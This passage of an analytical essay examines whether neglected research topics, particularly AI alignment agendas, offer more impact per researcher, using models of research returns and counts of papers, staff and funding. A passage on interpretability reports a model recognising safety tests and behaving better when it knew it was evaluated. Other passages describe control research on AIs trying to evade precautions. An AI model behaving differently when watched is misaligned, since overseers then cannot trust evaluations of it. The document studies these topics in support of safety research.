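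Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1 in their main results, which attributes the whole decline to harder ideas. They also tried 3/4, which counts 18 times as many researchers as 8.7 times as much effort, so ideas about transistors became 8.7 times harder to find. With λ at 0.2, the factor would be 1.8. Their data don't show which value is right, and they say that economists haven't agreed on one. Some have considered values above 1, since researchers can help one another. Bloom and colleagues also expect duplication to matter less when a field grows gradually than when it doubles in a year. Their study is good evidence that steady percentage gains take more and more research, but weak evidence that a small field offers more per person than a large one at the same stage.

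### How much do parallel researchers duplicate?

Economists call the effect that λ measures "stepping on toes". In the earlier example, a second researcher raised the chance of solving the hot problem from 50% to 75%, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.58. If the output of N researchers is proportional to N^λ, a newcomer adds 100^(1−λ) times as much in a field of 10 as in a field of 1,000, or 10 times as much when λ is 0.5.

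Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, combined published estimates of the exponent and found an average of around 0.2. At that value, doubling research inputs raises output by only 15%, and a newcomer adds about 40 times as much in the small field as in the large one. In either field, average output per person would overstate the newcomer's marginal impact fivefold.

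The 0.2 figure may be too low for this purpose. Sequeira and Neves found that the exponent tends to be higher in studies that measure inputs as labour, which is the relevant measure for someone deciding where to work. It also tends to be higher in studies that use instrumental variables, a method meant to deal with problems such as badly measured inputs. They also found some evidence of publication bias.

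The estimates also come from research on economic growth, much of it about whole countries. AI Impacts says returns may increase for countries but decrease for universities, so an exponent estimated at one scale may not hold at another. Nobody seems to have estimated λ for a topic with ten researchers.

### Time spent catching up

Returns can fall as headcount grows even if ideas never get harder to find and nobody duplicates anyone's discoveries. Nunn, Horner and colleagues (2026) show this in *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities*, using a model in which each researcher's level of knowledge is a whole number. Each researcher acts at random moments, on average once per unit of time. They can innovate, which raises their own level by one, or assimilate by copying a colleague who knows more.

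In one version of the model, everybody knows who is ahead. The researchers at the frontier innovate and all the others catch up with them. The frontier advances about √(2N/π) steps per unit of time, which is roughly 2.5 steps with 10 researchers and 25 with 1,000. The larger community has a hundred times as many people but advances only ten times as fast, and a newcomer adds ten times as much in the smaller one. Each advance leaves behind almost everyone else, who must spend their next action catching up. The formula implies that about a quarter of all actions are innovations in a community of 10, compared with 2.5% in a community of 1,000.

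In the other version, researchers don't know anyone's level, including their own. Each innovates with a fixed probability and otherwise consults a random colleague, copying that colleague if the colleague is ahead. A lone researcher who always innovates advances one step per unit of time. By Nunn and colleagues' formulas, a pair can advance at most about 1.06 steps and a community of any size at most about 1.44, so extra people add almost nothing once the community is large. To reach these speeds, the pair has to spend about 95% of its time innovating and a very large community a little under 75%.

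This is a model without data, and some of its assumptions matter a lot. It assumes that researchers catch up in a single action however far behind they are, which probably understates how much there is to learn in an advanced field. It also assumes that knowledge lies along a single line. Nunn and colleagues think a tree would be more realistic, with similar dynamics on each branch. In that case, 1,000 people spread over 100 branches might behave like 100 communities of ten, and the size of the whole field would be a poor guide to how much a newcomer adds.

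They suggest that catching up may explain part of the decline that Bloom and colleagues attribute to ideas becoming harder to find. They also cite Chu and Evans as finding that progress per researcher is slower in larger fields, although that study measured citations, not progress.

### The case for logarithmic returns

The hundredfold ratio rests mostly on a theoretical argument. Cotton-Barratt (2015) proposes in *The law of logarithmic returns* that in an area with many different problems, total benefit grows roughly with the logarithm of the resources invested.

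The argument relies on the assumptions that the problems' difficulty varies smoothly over several orders of magnitude and that harder problems aren't systematically more or less valuable. Suppose an area has ten problems that take one year each, ten that take 10 years and ten that take 100. If researchers start with the easiest, the first ten solutions take 10 years of work, the next ten take 100 and the last ten take 1,000. Each batch adds roughly the same benefit but requires ten times as much work as the one before, so total benefit grows roughly with the logarithm of total work.

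Cotton-Barratt finds roughly logarithmic returns both when researchers know the value and difficulty of every problem and always take the best remaining one, and when they know nothing and work on everything at once. In the second case, though, returns can fall more slowly. For example, with 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the one before, doubling the total effort from 1,000 units to 2,000 cuts the marginal return by a factor of 1.4, compared with 2 for logarithmic returns. With 200 problems, the factor is 1.9. Cotton-Barratt doubts that this matters much in practice, because the slower decline comes from a shrinking list of problems, and researchers tend to find new questions as they work.

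Two of the assumptions are more worrying. If harder problems are also more valuable, returns fall more slowly, and if value rises in proportion to difficulty, they don't fall at all. Cotton-Barratt also excludes areas where one discovery is worth far more than all the others. A smooth curve describes such areas poorly, because most of the value depends on whether somebody makes that discovery.

Cotton-Barratt compares the logarithmic law with data on drug approvals, quality of life, past research progress and the fall in costs as an industry gains experience. These data give the law some support, but a logarithm is hard to distinguish from a power of N with a small exponent unless the data cover a very wide range. Cotton-Barratt also says that the approximation can fail near the beginning or end of a field. A topic with ten researchers is often near its beginning, so the law is least reliable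 for the neglected topics that people most want to use it to argue for.

### Set-up costs and missing colleagues

*A cause can be too neglected*, a forum post by an animal welfare researcher, explains why the first people to work on a topic might achieve little. Its examples are fish raised as bait and rodents fed to pet snakes, two problems that almost nobody works on. Anyone who starts on them has to build basic knowledge from scratch. A new organisation would consist entirely of beginners without mentors, and it would have to persuade funders to care about something they had never heard of. Somebody who joins an established cause, such as running suicide hotlines, can learn from experienced people and apply to existing funders.

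A commenter on the post argues that tractability already covers this. If the first 10% increase in resources goes on set-up costs, it solves very little of the problem, so tractability is low. That is correct, but it means that tractability depends on the field's size, so people can't score it separately and then add a bonus for neglectedness. The post's author replies that the formal framework is still true by definition but is confusing to use for new causes, and that it is easier to ask directly what one's own work could achieve.

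Whether a neglected topic is worth entering depends partly on how much work can be committed to it. Suppose a topic needs 20 person-years of groundwork before it produces anything. One researcher who stays for three years would achieve nothing directly, but five who stay for ten years would have 30 person-years left for productive work. A funder or a group might therefore do well to enter a topic that an individual should avoid, but a group that spreads itself over many neglected topics may never finish the groundwork for any of them.

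Some groundwork may also carry over from other fields. Another commenter suggested that animal advocates already know how to run campaigns against companies. The author doubted that this experience would help with bait fish, because the businesses involved have few customers who care about animal welfare, but agreed that experience with legislation would help. Early work can also be worth doing just to show other people whether the topic is promising.

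### Problems that pay off only at the end

Some research, such as developing a vaccine, has little value until it is complete. Critics of neglectedness argue that diminishing returns don't apply to such problems, because when a solution takes a fixed amount of work, every hour is equally necessary. A person who joins ten others on a problem that needs 1,000 people has no effect unless enough others join too.

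This argument is weaker when nobody knows how much work the solution will take, a case Cotton-Barratt covers in the first essay of the same series. Suppose a problem could take anything from 10 to 10,000 person-years, with each tenfold range equally likely. After 10 person-years without success, another 10 have a 10% chance of solving it. After 1,000 without success, another 1,000 have a 30% chance. Per person-year, work on the less-studied problem is about 33 times as likely to succeed. This is less than the 100-fold difference in work already done, because the long failure on the other problem shows that it isn't easy.

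Broi's *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change* raises the same issue for political reform. A law either passes or fails, so some last piece of effort is decisive, but campaigners rarely know in advance which piece that will be. The expected return on each additional effort can therefore diminish even though the actual return comes all at once.

Sometimes people know roughly where the threshold is. In early 2020, it was obvious that raising total spending on covid vaccines from $1 million to $2 million would not be enough to develop a vaccine and deliver it to billions of people. Early work could still have been valuable, but mainly by helping or attracting the much larger effort that had to follow.

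Broi also shows how a habit of looking for easy gains can make people miss projects like these. Alice and Bob can each join an ordinary project or an ambitious one. The ordinary project produces 0.6 with one person and 1 with both. The ambitious project produces nothing with one person and 2 with both. If both are on the ordinary project and one switches, the total falls from 1 to 0.6, so each has a reason to stay, even though switching together would double the total. Broi recommends considering what a group could do with all its resources before deciding what one member should do. The example doesn't show how common such projects are, and Broi finds it hard to name uncontroversial ones.

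*Neglectedness is overrated*, another forum post, makes a related argument, citing social movements that succeeded because many people joined them. A commenter replied that extra effort on a popular cause has to compete with other uses of the same time and money, but that nobody considers it wasted. A mass movement's success also shows that its members achieved a lot together, but not how much one more member would have added.

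### What other people's choices reveal

All of these comparisons assume that the two fields are equally valuable, but people don't choose fields at random. If everyone else had the same values as the newcomer and knew what each problem was worth, they would move between fields until one more person added the same amount in each. With logarithmic returns, two fields would then settle at 1,000 and 10 people only if the larger one was 100 times as valuable, which would exactly cancel the small field's advantage. A field would have no researchers only if even the first person would add less there than elsewhere.

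Real researchers are far from this ideal, as the neglected genes showed, but their choices can still be evidence of which fields are promising. The small field's advantage is therefore more credible if the newcomer can explain the neglect by something other than a lack of promise, such as funders not caring about an outcome that the newcomer values. Defenders of the framework agree, and say that in practice they look at why a problem is neglected.

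The critics also ask why we should expect diminishing returns at all. In a competitive market, a company with increasing returns can expand, cut its prices and take customers from its rivals until the returns stop increasing. A research field with increasing returns has no such way to attract funding, so it could stay too small indefinitely. Defenders answer that problems differ enormously in difficulty and that no project can scale forever, since it can't save more lives than there are people. This is a good reason to expect returns to fall eventually, but not to assume they are already falling in a field of ten researchers.

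Another objection is that the headcount leaves out personal fit. The argument is that people differ more than fields do, so a researcher could add more in a crowded field that suits them than in an empty one that doesn't. 80,000 Hours accepts this and treats fit as a separate factor, which it thinks can differ by as much as a hundredfold between problems. On that estimate, fit could cancel the whole advantage of a small field even if returns are logarithmic.

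The other is that "resources" combines money with people. A simple way to separate them, from the same debate, is to set effective resources equal to the square root of funding times the square root of the number of researchers. If funding quadruples while the number of researchers stays the same, one more researcher adds twice as much to effective resources as before. A topic can therefore look crowded because it has a lot of funding, and still have too few researchers.

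## How concentrated are AI research and its alignment topics?

How much one more researcher adds depends on how many people already work on a topic, and nobody has an exact count for topics in AI alignment. The available counts of keywords, papers and staff all show attention concentrated on a few topics, but they give different sizes for the smaller ones.

### Where computer scientists' attention goes

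The broadest evidence comes from *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, an October 2026 study of 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. That averages about 200,000 papers a year, twice the highest annual figure in Chu and Evans's predictions. James Evans co-wrote this study, the one with Chu, and the one on AI use in the natural sciences, so the three aren't fully independent evidence that attention is narrowing.

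The keyword Gini coefficient, which measures how unevenly papers are spread across prominent terms, stayed at about 0.26 until the transformer appeared in 2017, then rose to 0.33 by 2025. If a fifth of terms were equally popular and the rest equally obscure, the popular fifth would get 46% of mentions at 0.26 and 53% at 0.33.

The growing number of papers probably doesn't explain the break, because the coefficient hardly moved during 27 earlier years of growth. A change in vocabulary might explain some of it. If people who used to write about parsers, translators and classifiers now all write about language models, the coefficient rises even if they still work on separate problems.

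Citation inequality also rose, from 0.60 to a peak of 0.69. This is weaker evidence because the calculation leaves out papers with no citations that year, which can produce an increase by itself.

The study reports that 53.8% of researchers' topic switches ended in AI. Up to half could have ended there even if every subfield had stayed the same size, because as many researchers would have entered AI as left it. The study recorded 918,862 switches over 36 years, so 53.8% implies that moves into AI exceeded moves out by at least about 70,000.

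These switches are also only between three subfields: AI, systems and theory. The AI category covers everything from computer vision to QR codes, so somebody who moves from image recognition to alignment isn't counted as switching. But a systems researcher who publishes one paper a year can be counted as switching after a single AI paper.

The study finds that researchers are most likely to move into AI at an academic age (years since first paper) of 31.8. It describes these researchers as mid-career, but the figure suggests they are later in their careers.

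Reviewers' average confidence in their judgements also fell from 3.9 to 2.9 on a five-point scale between 2017 and 2025, in a sample of 73,089 reviews. Some of the fall may come from a change in the sample, since ICLR, a large machine learning conference, is the only listed venue with reviews from before 2021. If the fall is real, it fits Chu and Evans's idea that overloaded reviewers judge papers by their resemblance to familiar work.

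A common response to overloaded peer review is to make people who submit more papers review more. The study simulates this with 100 scientists, five of whom write about a third of the papers. Without the rule, those five would do about 5% of the reviewing if differences in topic are ignored. Under the strongest version of the rule, they do about a third, and accepted papers cluster around their tastes. However, the simulated reviewers penalise a paper's distance from their own taste 7.5 times as heavily as its distance from the author's expertise, which stands in for quality. The rule would narrow the field less if reviewers gave more weight to quality.

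### Counting nouns as ideas

The study treats each distinct noun in a title or abstract as an idea. A noun is stable if at least ten papers use it in each of two consecutive years. It counts as a new idea when it first becomes stable and as a dead one after three years in a row without being stable, though it can come back later.

The share of new ideas jumped after AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that started the deep learning boom, and again after the transformer, but faded both times. In each cycle, the stock of active ideas grew towards a ceiling and then dropped below it, with a larger drop after the transformer. The study concludes that bigger breakthroughs exhaust their ideas faster.

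Nouns are a crude stand-in for ideas. Computer scientists already used the words "attention" and "alignment" for other things before 2017, so counting nouns misses their newer meanings. It also counts the name of a new dataset or product as a new idea, even if nothing else about the work is new. The results hold when the study counts noun phrases, which include terms like "reward model". But those phrases can include articles, so "a reward model" and "the reward model" might count as two ideas.

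The ten-paper threshold is a bigger problem for anyone interested in neglected topics, because a term that appears in only nine papers a year never counts as an idea, however good those papers are.

The most recent years are also hard to judge. An idea counts as stable in 2024 only if ten papers use it in 2025, and the data come from a December 2025 snapshot, before the database had all of that year's papers. The missing papers would make recent ideas seem to be fading. According to the study, the period since large language models took off is too short for a definite claim.

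The evidence that exhaustion is getting steeper is thin. The study fits a separate growth curve with six adjustable parameters to each cycle. The AlexNet cycle (2012 to 2017) has about six yearly data points, and such a curve can fit almost any six points. Three cycles are also too few to establish a trend.

In structural biology, the same method finds two waves of new ideas. The first came with improvements in cryo-electron microscopy, which images frozen molecules, and the second with AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures. AlphaFold's wave of new terms was smaller, but the number of active ideas grew strongly. The study attributes this growth to AlphaFold reviving dormant topics by solving structures that older methods could not. A dominant method can therefore reopen neglected topics as well as draw people away from them.

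### Can a narrow field move fast?

Concentration hasn't visibly slowed AI research so far. Even by the noun count, AI produced more new ideas and lost fewer old ones than the rest of computer science, and its lead in new ideas grew with each breakthrough.

Pretraining loss measures progress more directly. It shows how badly a language model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's figures for 13 models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*).

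Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed these figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and then at a rate of about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

In *gw's Shortform*, forum commenter gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, so ordinary research progress from that period may have reached its models all at once. The sevenfold figure would then reflect a backlog more than a lasting change in the speed of research.

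Loss also doesn't capture part of what makes a model useful. According to Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code. Two broader capability measures haven't broken their trends in the same way, according to the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026). METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use additional output.

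Even so, the acceleration counts against the idea that narrow attention has already made progress slow, at least at OpenAI. Narrow attention can easily coexist with fast progress, because putting most people and money into one line of research is a good way to advance it, and a lower loss is an advance along the line that already dominates. The October study is about where the next line of research will come from, which a loss curve doesn't measure. It also counts only published papers, and AI companies keep much of their best work on training private.

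### Safety papers at the main conferences

Alignment papers are a tiny part of computer science, so we can learn little about them from keywords across the whole field. A 2026 project provides a more useful count. It used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three largest machine learning conferences, based on their titles and abstracts. It labelled 2,328 of them, or 4.2%, as AI safety papers.

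The yearly number of accepted safety papers rose from 9 in 2019 to 999 in 2026, even though the 2026 figure doesn't include NeurIPS. The conferences' growth explains little of this rise. If safety had kept its 2019 share of accepted papers, it would have had about 40 in 2026.

| Topic | Papers, 2019–2026 | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28.2% |
| Alignment training | 457 | 19.6% |
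| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 12.8% |
| Red-teaming | 286 | 12.3% |
| Safeguards | 199 | 8.5% |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 7.0% |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 1.5% |
| Agent foundations | 27 | 1.2% |
| Control | 9 | 0.4% |
| Model organisms | 5 | 0.2% |
| Seven other topics combined | 192 | 8.2% |

Interpretability, the study of how models work inside, and alignment training, which tries to instil the intended behaviour, account for almost half of the papers. Agent foundations, the mathematical theory of agents, has about one paper for every 24 on interpretability. For every 73 interpretability papers, there is one on control, which covers ways to use an AI system safely even if the system is trying to get round the precautions.

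The Gini coefficient across all 17 topics is about 0.65. We can't compare this with the 0.33 for keywords, because the coefficient depends on how finely the project divided the field. Splitting interpretability into five equal topics would lower it to 0.54, even with the same papers.

The boundaries between topics affect the counts for small topics most. Each paper has only one label, so a paper on monitoring an untrusted model may count under monitoring, which has 53 papers, instead of control. A paper that builds a model organism to study deception could count under scheming and deception instead of model organisms. A few such decisions could double the count for control or model organisms but would hardly change the count for interpretability.

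Adversarial robustness, the study of how to make models withstand inputs designed to fool them, was the largest alignment topic from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Research on monitoring, scheming and tests for dangerous capabilities grew from almost nothing.

Much of the growth came from people outside the established safety community. Of the nine papers in 2019, five had a link to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with available text did. This count is a minimum because the project searched for a fixed list of names and could have missed some acknowledgements.

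### What conference counts leave out

Conference counts omit rejected papers, unsubmitted work, workshop papers, company reports and forum posts. A keyword search of arXiv found 3,813 safety papers from 2025, about five times the 744 that the three conferences accepted that year. The two counts are based on different definitions of safety, so the ratio is only rough.

Conference counts distort the topics' shares because they miss a much larger proportion of the work on some topics than on others. The 2025 edition of Arb Research's yearly review of technical AI safety lists 22 items on control from a single year, while the conferences accepted only nine control papers in eight years. For agent foundations, the review lists ten items, while the conferences averaged between three and four papers a year.

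Conference counts make some alignment topics look more neglected than they are. A proof about idealised agents fits poorly at a conference where most papers report experiments, and a blog post may be a faster way to get a proposal for supervising a company's AI agents to the people who need it.

### Growth, absorption and money

A 2026 genealogy of AI safety follows research directions over a longer period. It combines a hand-collected list of 323 events, such as grants, publications and new organisations, with yearly keyword searches of arXiv.

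In these searches, the fastest-growing topic was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Papers on RLHF and closely related methods rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, a 71-fold increase. Interpretability papers rose from 69 to 657 over the same period, a little under tenfold. That roughly kept pace with all safety papers, which rose about elevenfold, from 351 to 3,813.

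RLHF grew so fast because it became a standard part of training commercial language models. Many of its 1,777 papers are probably about making models more useful and have little to do with safety. Counting them as alignment research makes the topic look extremely crowded, but leaving them out makes it look as though safety researchers have lost interest in a method that became standard practice. Neither count shows how many people still work on RLHF's safety problems.

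Agent foundations, by contrast, barely appears in the searches before 2024 because authors only recently began to use the term, although the work itself is much older.

Money and papers often went to different topics. The genealogy records about $1 million in individual grants for interpretability, which has about 37 times as many papers as expected from that funding at the field's average number of papers per dollar. Agent foundations, governance and scalable oversight (ways to supervise AI systems on tasks that people struggle to judge) have fewer papers than expected from their grants, so agent foundations looks more neglected in papers than in funding.

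The 37-fold gap is misleading evidence that interpretability lacks money, though, because it leaves out investment in start-ups and what AI companies spend on their own researchers. Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, raised $50 million in a single round. Adding that round to the grants would turn interpretability's surplus of papers into a slight shortage.

Funding for a topic can change quickly. Evaluations, which test what AI models can do and how they behave, had no individual grants on record before 2024 but then received about $97 million, nearly all of it by the end of 2025. Most of this money came from new government institutes, and some of the figures are announced budgets that the institutes may not have spent.

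The genealogy's event list can't show how much activity grew, because its author recorded recent years in far more detail than early ones. In the paper counts, broad phrases match papers on other subjects, one paper can count under several directions, and 2026 covers only six months. The total of 3,813 counts each paper once, so it is more reliable than the figures for single directions.

### How many people work on each topic?

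Arb Research's review comes closest to the number that the neglectedness argument needs. For many research agendas, it estimates how many people work on them, in full-time equivalents:

| Agenda | Estimated full-time staff | Items listed for the year |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment (adjusting models' behaviour through training) | over 500 | 18 |
| Reverse engineering of models | 100–200 | 33 |
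| Sparse coding (splitting a model's internal activity into simpler features) | 50–100 | 44 |
| Evaluations for scheming | 30–60 | 7 |
| Monitoring of models' written reasoning | 10–100 | 17 |
| Control | 5–50 | 22 |
| Natural abstractions (a theory of how minds form concepts) | 1–10 | 10 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda (a mathematical theory of agents and alignment) | 3 | 6 |

Iterative alignment has the most staff of any agenda but fewer listed items than control. Most of its staff are at AI companies, where improving the next model matters more than publishing. The lists are selective, so we can't use them to calculate output per person, but they show that a topic with few papers can have many people working on it.

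Arb Research spent only about two hours on each entry and says its writers aren't specialists in most of the topics. *Methodology*, which describes how they compiled the review, adds that they used only public information and that people can appear under several agendas. Adding up the estimates would count some people more than once.

The ranges are too wide to calculate a newcomer's contribution when it depends on field size. The range for control includes both five and fifty people, and with logarithmic returns, a newcomer would add ten times as much to a field of five as to a field of fifty. We can still be fairly confident about which of sparse coding and natural abstractions is smaller, because they differ by a factor of at least five even at the nearest ends of their ranges.

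Estimates of concentration depend as much on what counts as alignment research as on how precisely staff are counted. A separate 2025 count found about 600 full-time staff in the whole technical safety field, barely more than Arb Research estimates for iterative alignment alone. It included only 85 people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind combined, so it must have left out most of the companies' staff who train models to behave well. If their work counts as alignment research, the field is about twice as large and its most crowded topic is far more crowded.

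Staff numbers have also grown much more slowly than papers. *Methodology* puts the field's growth at around 20% a year, while safety papers at the three conferences doubled between 2024 and 2025. Researchers from elsewhere in machine learning who write an occasional safety paper would explain much of the difference. For someone choosing a topic, a surge in such papers may mean more competition for attention but not many more people who will stay to work on the harder problems.

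### Safety and ethics as separate communities

A topic with few safety researchers may have many researchers in AI ethics, which studies harms such as biased decisions. Roytburg and Miller (2026), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. More than 80% of collaborations were within either the safety or the ethics community, and 5% of papers accounted for over 85% of the links between the two communities.

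Some separation would appear even if people chose co-authors at random. Half of collaborations would stay within one community if the two were equal in size, and 68% would if one had 80% of the researchers. The observed figure is higher than both, so the divide is real, but it is less extreme than the figure suggests if one community is much larger. A safety researcher should check whether ethics researchers study a problem under another name before concluding that nobody works on it.

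Within AI safety, *What holds AI safety together?* found a much more connected community. In a sample of 200 well-known papers, over 95% of the 1,815 authors belonged to a single co-author network, although the leading AI companies collaborated less widely than universities did. The sample leaves out most of the field, and commenters pointed out that one fellowship programme alone had contributed to about 185 papers. Well-known papers also tend to have many authors. This sample has about nine different authors per paper, so a few people who appear on several papers are enough to link almost everyone.

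## Do neglected alignment topics yield outsized impact?

Nobody has measured whether researchers on small alignment topics reduce risk more than researchers on large ones. People who recommend neglected topics rely on general arguments, and two of the best known suit very different kinds of newcomers. Evidence from other fields doesn't answer the question, because it concerns larger fields, different outcomes and longer periods.

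### Many small chances

In 2023 AE Studio, a software consultancy that puts some of its profits into alignment research, argued for working on neglected topics because researchers have explored little of the vast space of plausible approaches. The popular agendas may only be better than similar approaches, so AE Studio prefers to take "many shots on goal" with approaches that few people are trying.

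It supports this with a simple model. If there are 100 neglected approaches, each with an independent 1% chance of being crucial, the chance that at least one is crucial is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63

With 1,000 approaches, it is over 99%.

But 63% is the chance that at least one of the 100 approaches is crucial, and finding it could mean working on all of them. Shallow Review's *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach* puts AE Studio's alignment staff at about 15. If a team that size can pursue ten approaches, the chance that at least one of them is crucial is just under 10%. The 1% chance for each approach is also an assumption. If it were 0.1%, the chance that any of the 100 is crucial would be only 9.5%.

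AE Studio says it assumes independence for simplicity, but the assumption matters a lot. Suppose there is a 10% chance that neuroscience is useful for alignment at all, and that if it is, each of 100 neuroscience ideas has a 10% chance of being crucial. Each idea still has a 1% chance overall, but the chance that any of them is crucial can't exceed 10%. Of AE Studio's ten listed ideas, three rely on brain-computer interfaces and at least two more draw on neuroscience, so they could easily fail together. The model also leaves out what the same people would have added to an established agenda.

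AE Studio chose neglected ideas that had a reasonable chance of helping and that its own staff could work on. The first was to reverse-engineer how the brain produces empathy and other social behaviour. AE Studio suggests this is neglected because alignment researchers mostly trained in mathematics and computer science, and because they may confuse learning from the brain with assuming that AI will work like one. If that is right, a team with neuroscientists has an advantage over most alignment researchers in this area. One result of the work is self-other overlap, which AE Studio describes as training a model to represent itself and others in similar ways without losing performance.

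More recently, AE Studio has argued that alignment will survive further training only if it also makes the model more capable. If so, AI companies would have a commercial reason to look for the same methods, and someone else might soon find whatever AE Studio finds.

### Easy problems and hard ones

John Wentworth, a critic of the field, thinks alignment researchers neglect the most important topics because those topics are hard. His 2024 essay *The Field of AI Alignment* compares most of them to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see there. He says they work where they can make progress instead of on the problems that could decide whether humanity survives.

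He describes two invented newcomers. Alice works on getting an AI system to reveal what it knows even when people can't check its answers. After a few months she correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and she leaves for governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a judge. He has some toy results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. When enough people make decisions like these, the field ends up working on easy problems, whether or not they are the right ones.

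Wentworth also thinks that newcomers who glimpse the hard part of a problem see no way to start, so they turn to something easier and then find a justification. He says AI companies favour theories of alignment that allow them to keep racing. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports a milder form of company influence. A former OpenAI employee told the magazine that the company's review of publications affected which projects people would take on, since few want to spend months on something they can't publish.

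Wentworth doesn't recommend sending more ordinary graduates into the hard topics. He thinks progress there takes roughly the skills of a physics postdoc, and he blames recruitment through effective altruism's student groups for bringing in people who lack those skills. If he is right, a typical newcomer to a neglected topic should expect to end up like Alice. AE Studio's argument is more encouraging, because it implies that people have overlooked many good ideas by accident.

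The publication record fits a drift away from theory. According to *Whose Safety?* (2026), agent foundations fell from 17.6% of AI safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025, while the combined share of robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling rose from 18% to 60%. However, the 2020 figure may rest on very few papers, since 6 papers out of 34 would give 17.6%. Agent foundations could also have lost share without losing researchers, because most newcomers chose other topics. If the same number of agent foundations papers appeared each year, their share would fall this far once the total number of AI safety papers had grown 29-fold.

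Wentworth's essay also doesn't show that the newcomers chose badly. A critical review posted under it says that much of this supposed streetlighting is sensible prioritisation by tractability. The essay assumes the opposite and links to other posts for the arguments. It is therefore more useful as an account of how a field could neglect important problems than as evidence that alignment has done so.

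### Work that nobody calls alignment

A topic with few alignment researchers may still benefit from a lot of work by researchers outside the field. In the 2020 forum post *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, a PhD student estimated that 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists were working on AI. Some of them study problems that matter for alignment, such as how to infer a person's goals from their behaviour. The student assumed this adjacent work was 80% less effective than work aimed directly at advanced AI, and still concluded that academia could be contributing about as much as the safety community.

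If 1% of the effort of 90,000 academics is relevant, that equals 900 full-time researchers, or 180 after the discount. In 2017, 80,000 Hours thought that fewer than 100 people were working directly on AI safety. The 1% is made up for illustration, and the post describes its exact estimates as low-confidence.

One commenter thought the safety community was producing about 70% of the value. If 100 direct researchers produced 70% and 900 academics produced the rest, each direct researcher produced as much value as 21 academics, which implies a discount of 95% instead of 80%. The commenter also pointed out that the post lists nine academic contributions from about two decades and two from the safety community in a single year that seem more important.

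Another reply was that almost every cause has a large academic field next to it. Many scientists study animals, for example, but few people would conclude from this that animal welfare isn't neglected. The post's author largely accepts this point and still considers AI safety highly neglected relative to its importance.

This outside help is spread unevenly, which matters to somebody choosing between alignment topics. Anyone who sells or uses AI wants it to be robust, so a count of alignment researchers badly understates the work on robustness. Few companies need a mathematical theory of idealised agents, so that topic gets less outside help. Counting adjacent work could therefore widen the gap between crowded and neglected topics. Taking adjacent work into account can also prevent duplication. Transformer reports complaints from language-processing researchers that newcomers to interpretability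 keep rediscovering existing methods.

### What a crowded agenda provides

People on an established agenda share tools and can test one another's methods. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* shows how much that can matter, but it also describes a crowd that pursued one research direction too far.

The DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which try to split a model's internal activity into simpler features. It judged them by how accurately they reconstructed that activity, and learned little about whether they were useful. When the team tried them on practical tasks, the results were often poor. The team concluded that they were good for discovering unexpected things inside a model, but not good enough to justify how much the field was investing in them.

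Interpretability skills were still useful. When Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the measured rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%, because the model often recognised the tests and behaved well. Interpretability researchers found the direction in the model's internal activity that represented this recognition, and when they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. Their best method used a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

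The DeepMind team now wants interpretability researchers to apply their skills to important problems that others neglect, and to check their progress on tasks with a measurable result. They can then work on a less crowded problem without a large pivot. The team thinks it is usually best to wait for better models when today's models offer hardly any way to test an idea.

Wentworth would object that the most dangerous problems may offer no such tests. This is their main disagreement, and paper counts can't resolve it. If methods that work on current models will mostly work on much more capable ones, the crowded empirical topics deserve many of their researchers. But the field could improve on every test and remain unprepared if those methods fail exactly when a model becomes dangerous. AE Studio is closer to DeepMind here than its choice of topics suggests, since it also wants to find out quickly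 which ideas work.

Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, told Robert Wiblin in July 2025 that he had changed his mind in a related way. He had once thought interpretability had a low chance of being an incredibly big deal, and now thought it had a high chance of being a medium-sized one. Someone who thinks only a complete solution is enough may reasonably prefer the small chance of a bigger success.

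### Where funders see gaps

Some funders now seek out neglected work. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs a fund for alignment and control research, and *The Alignment Project Research Agenda*, which AISI published, says that it deliberately focuses on areas the safety community underrates. AISI reports that over 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries, and that 60 projects received funding. Evidently, many more researchers were willing to do this work than were already doing it. This suggests that part of what had been missing was money or a clear way into the field, though it doesn't show that the applicants' ideas are good.

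UK AISI also plans to make entry easier by finding gaps in existing alignment proposals and turning them into well-defined problems within established fields. A mathematician could work on a neglected part of alignment while using familiar methods and citing familiar papers, which should avoid most of the pivot penalty.

In 2025, Open Philanthropy, long the field's largest philanthropic funder, invited technical proposals in 21 research directions. These included theory and well-populated areas such as adversarial testing, so the call was not limited to neglected topics. Michael Dickens reviewed 34 areas of AI safety for the think tank Rethink Priorities and found policy advocacy and communication neglected. If he is right, some of the best neglected work isn't research, and studies of papers don't cover it.

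### From fields to alignment topics

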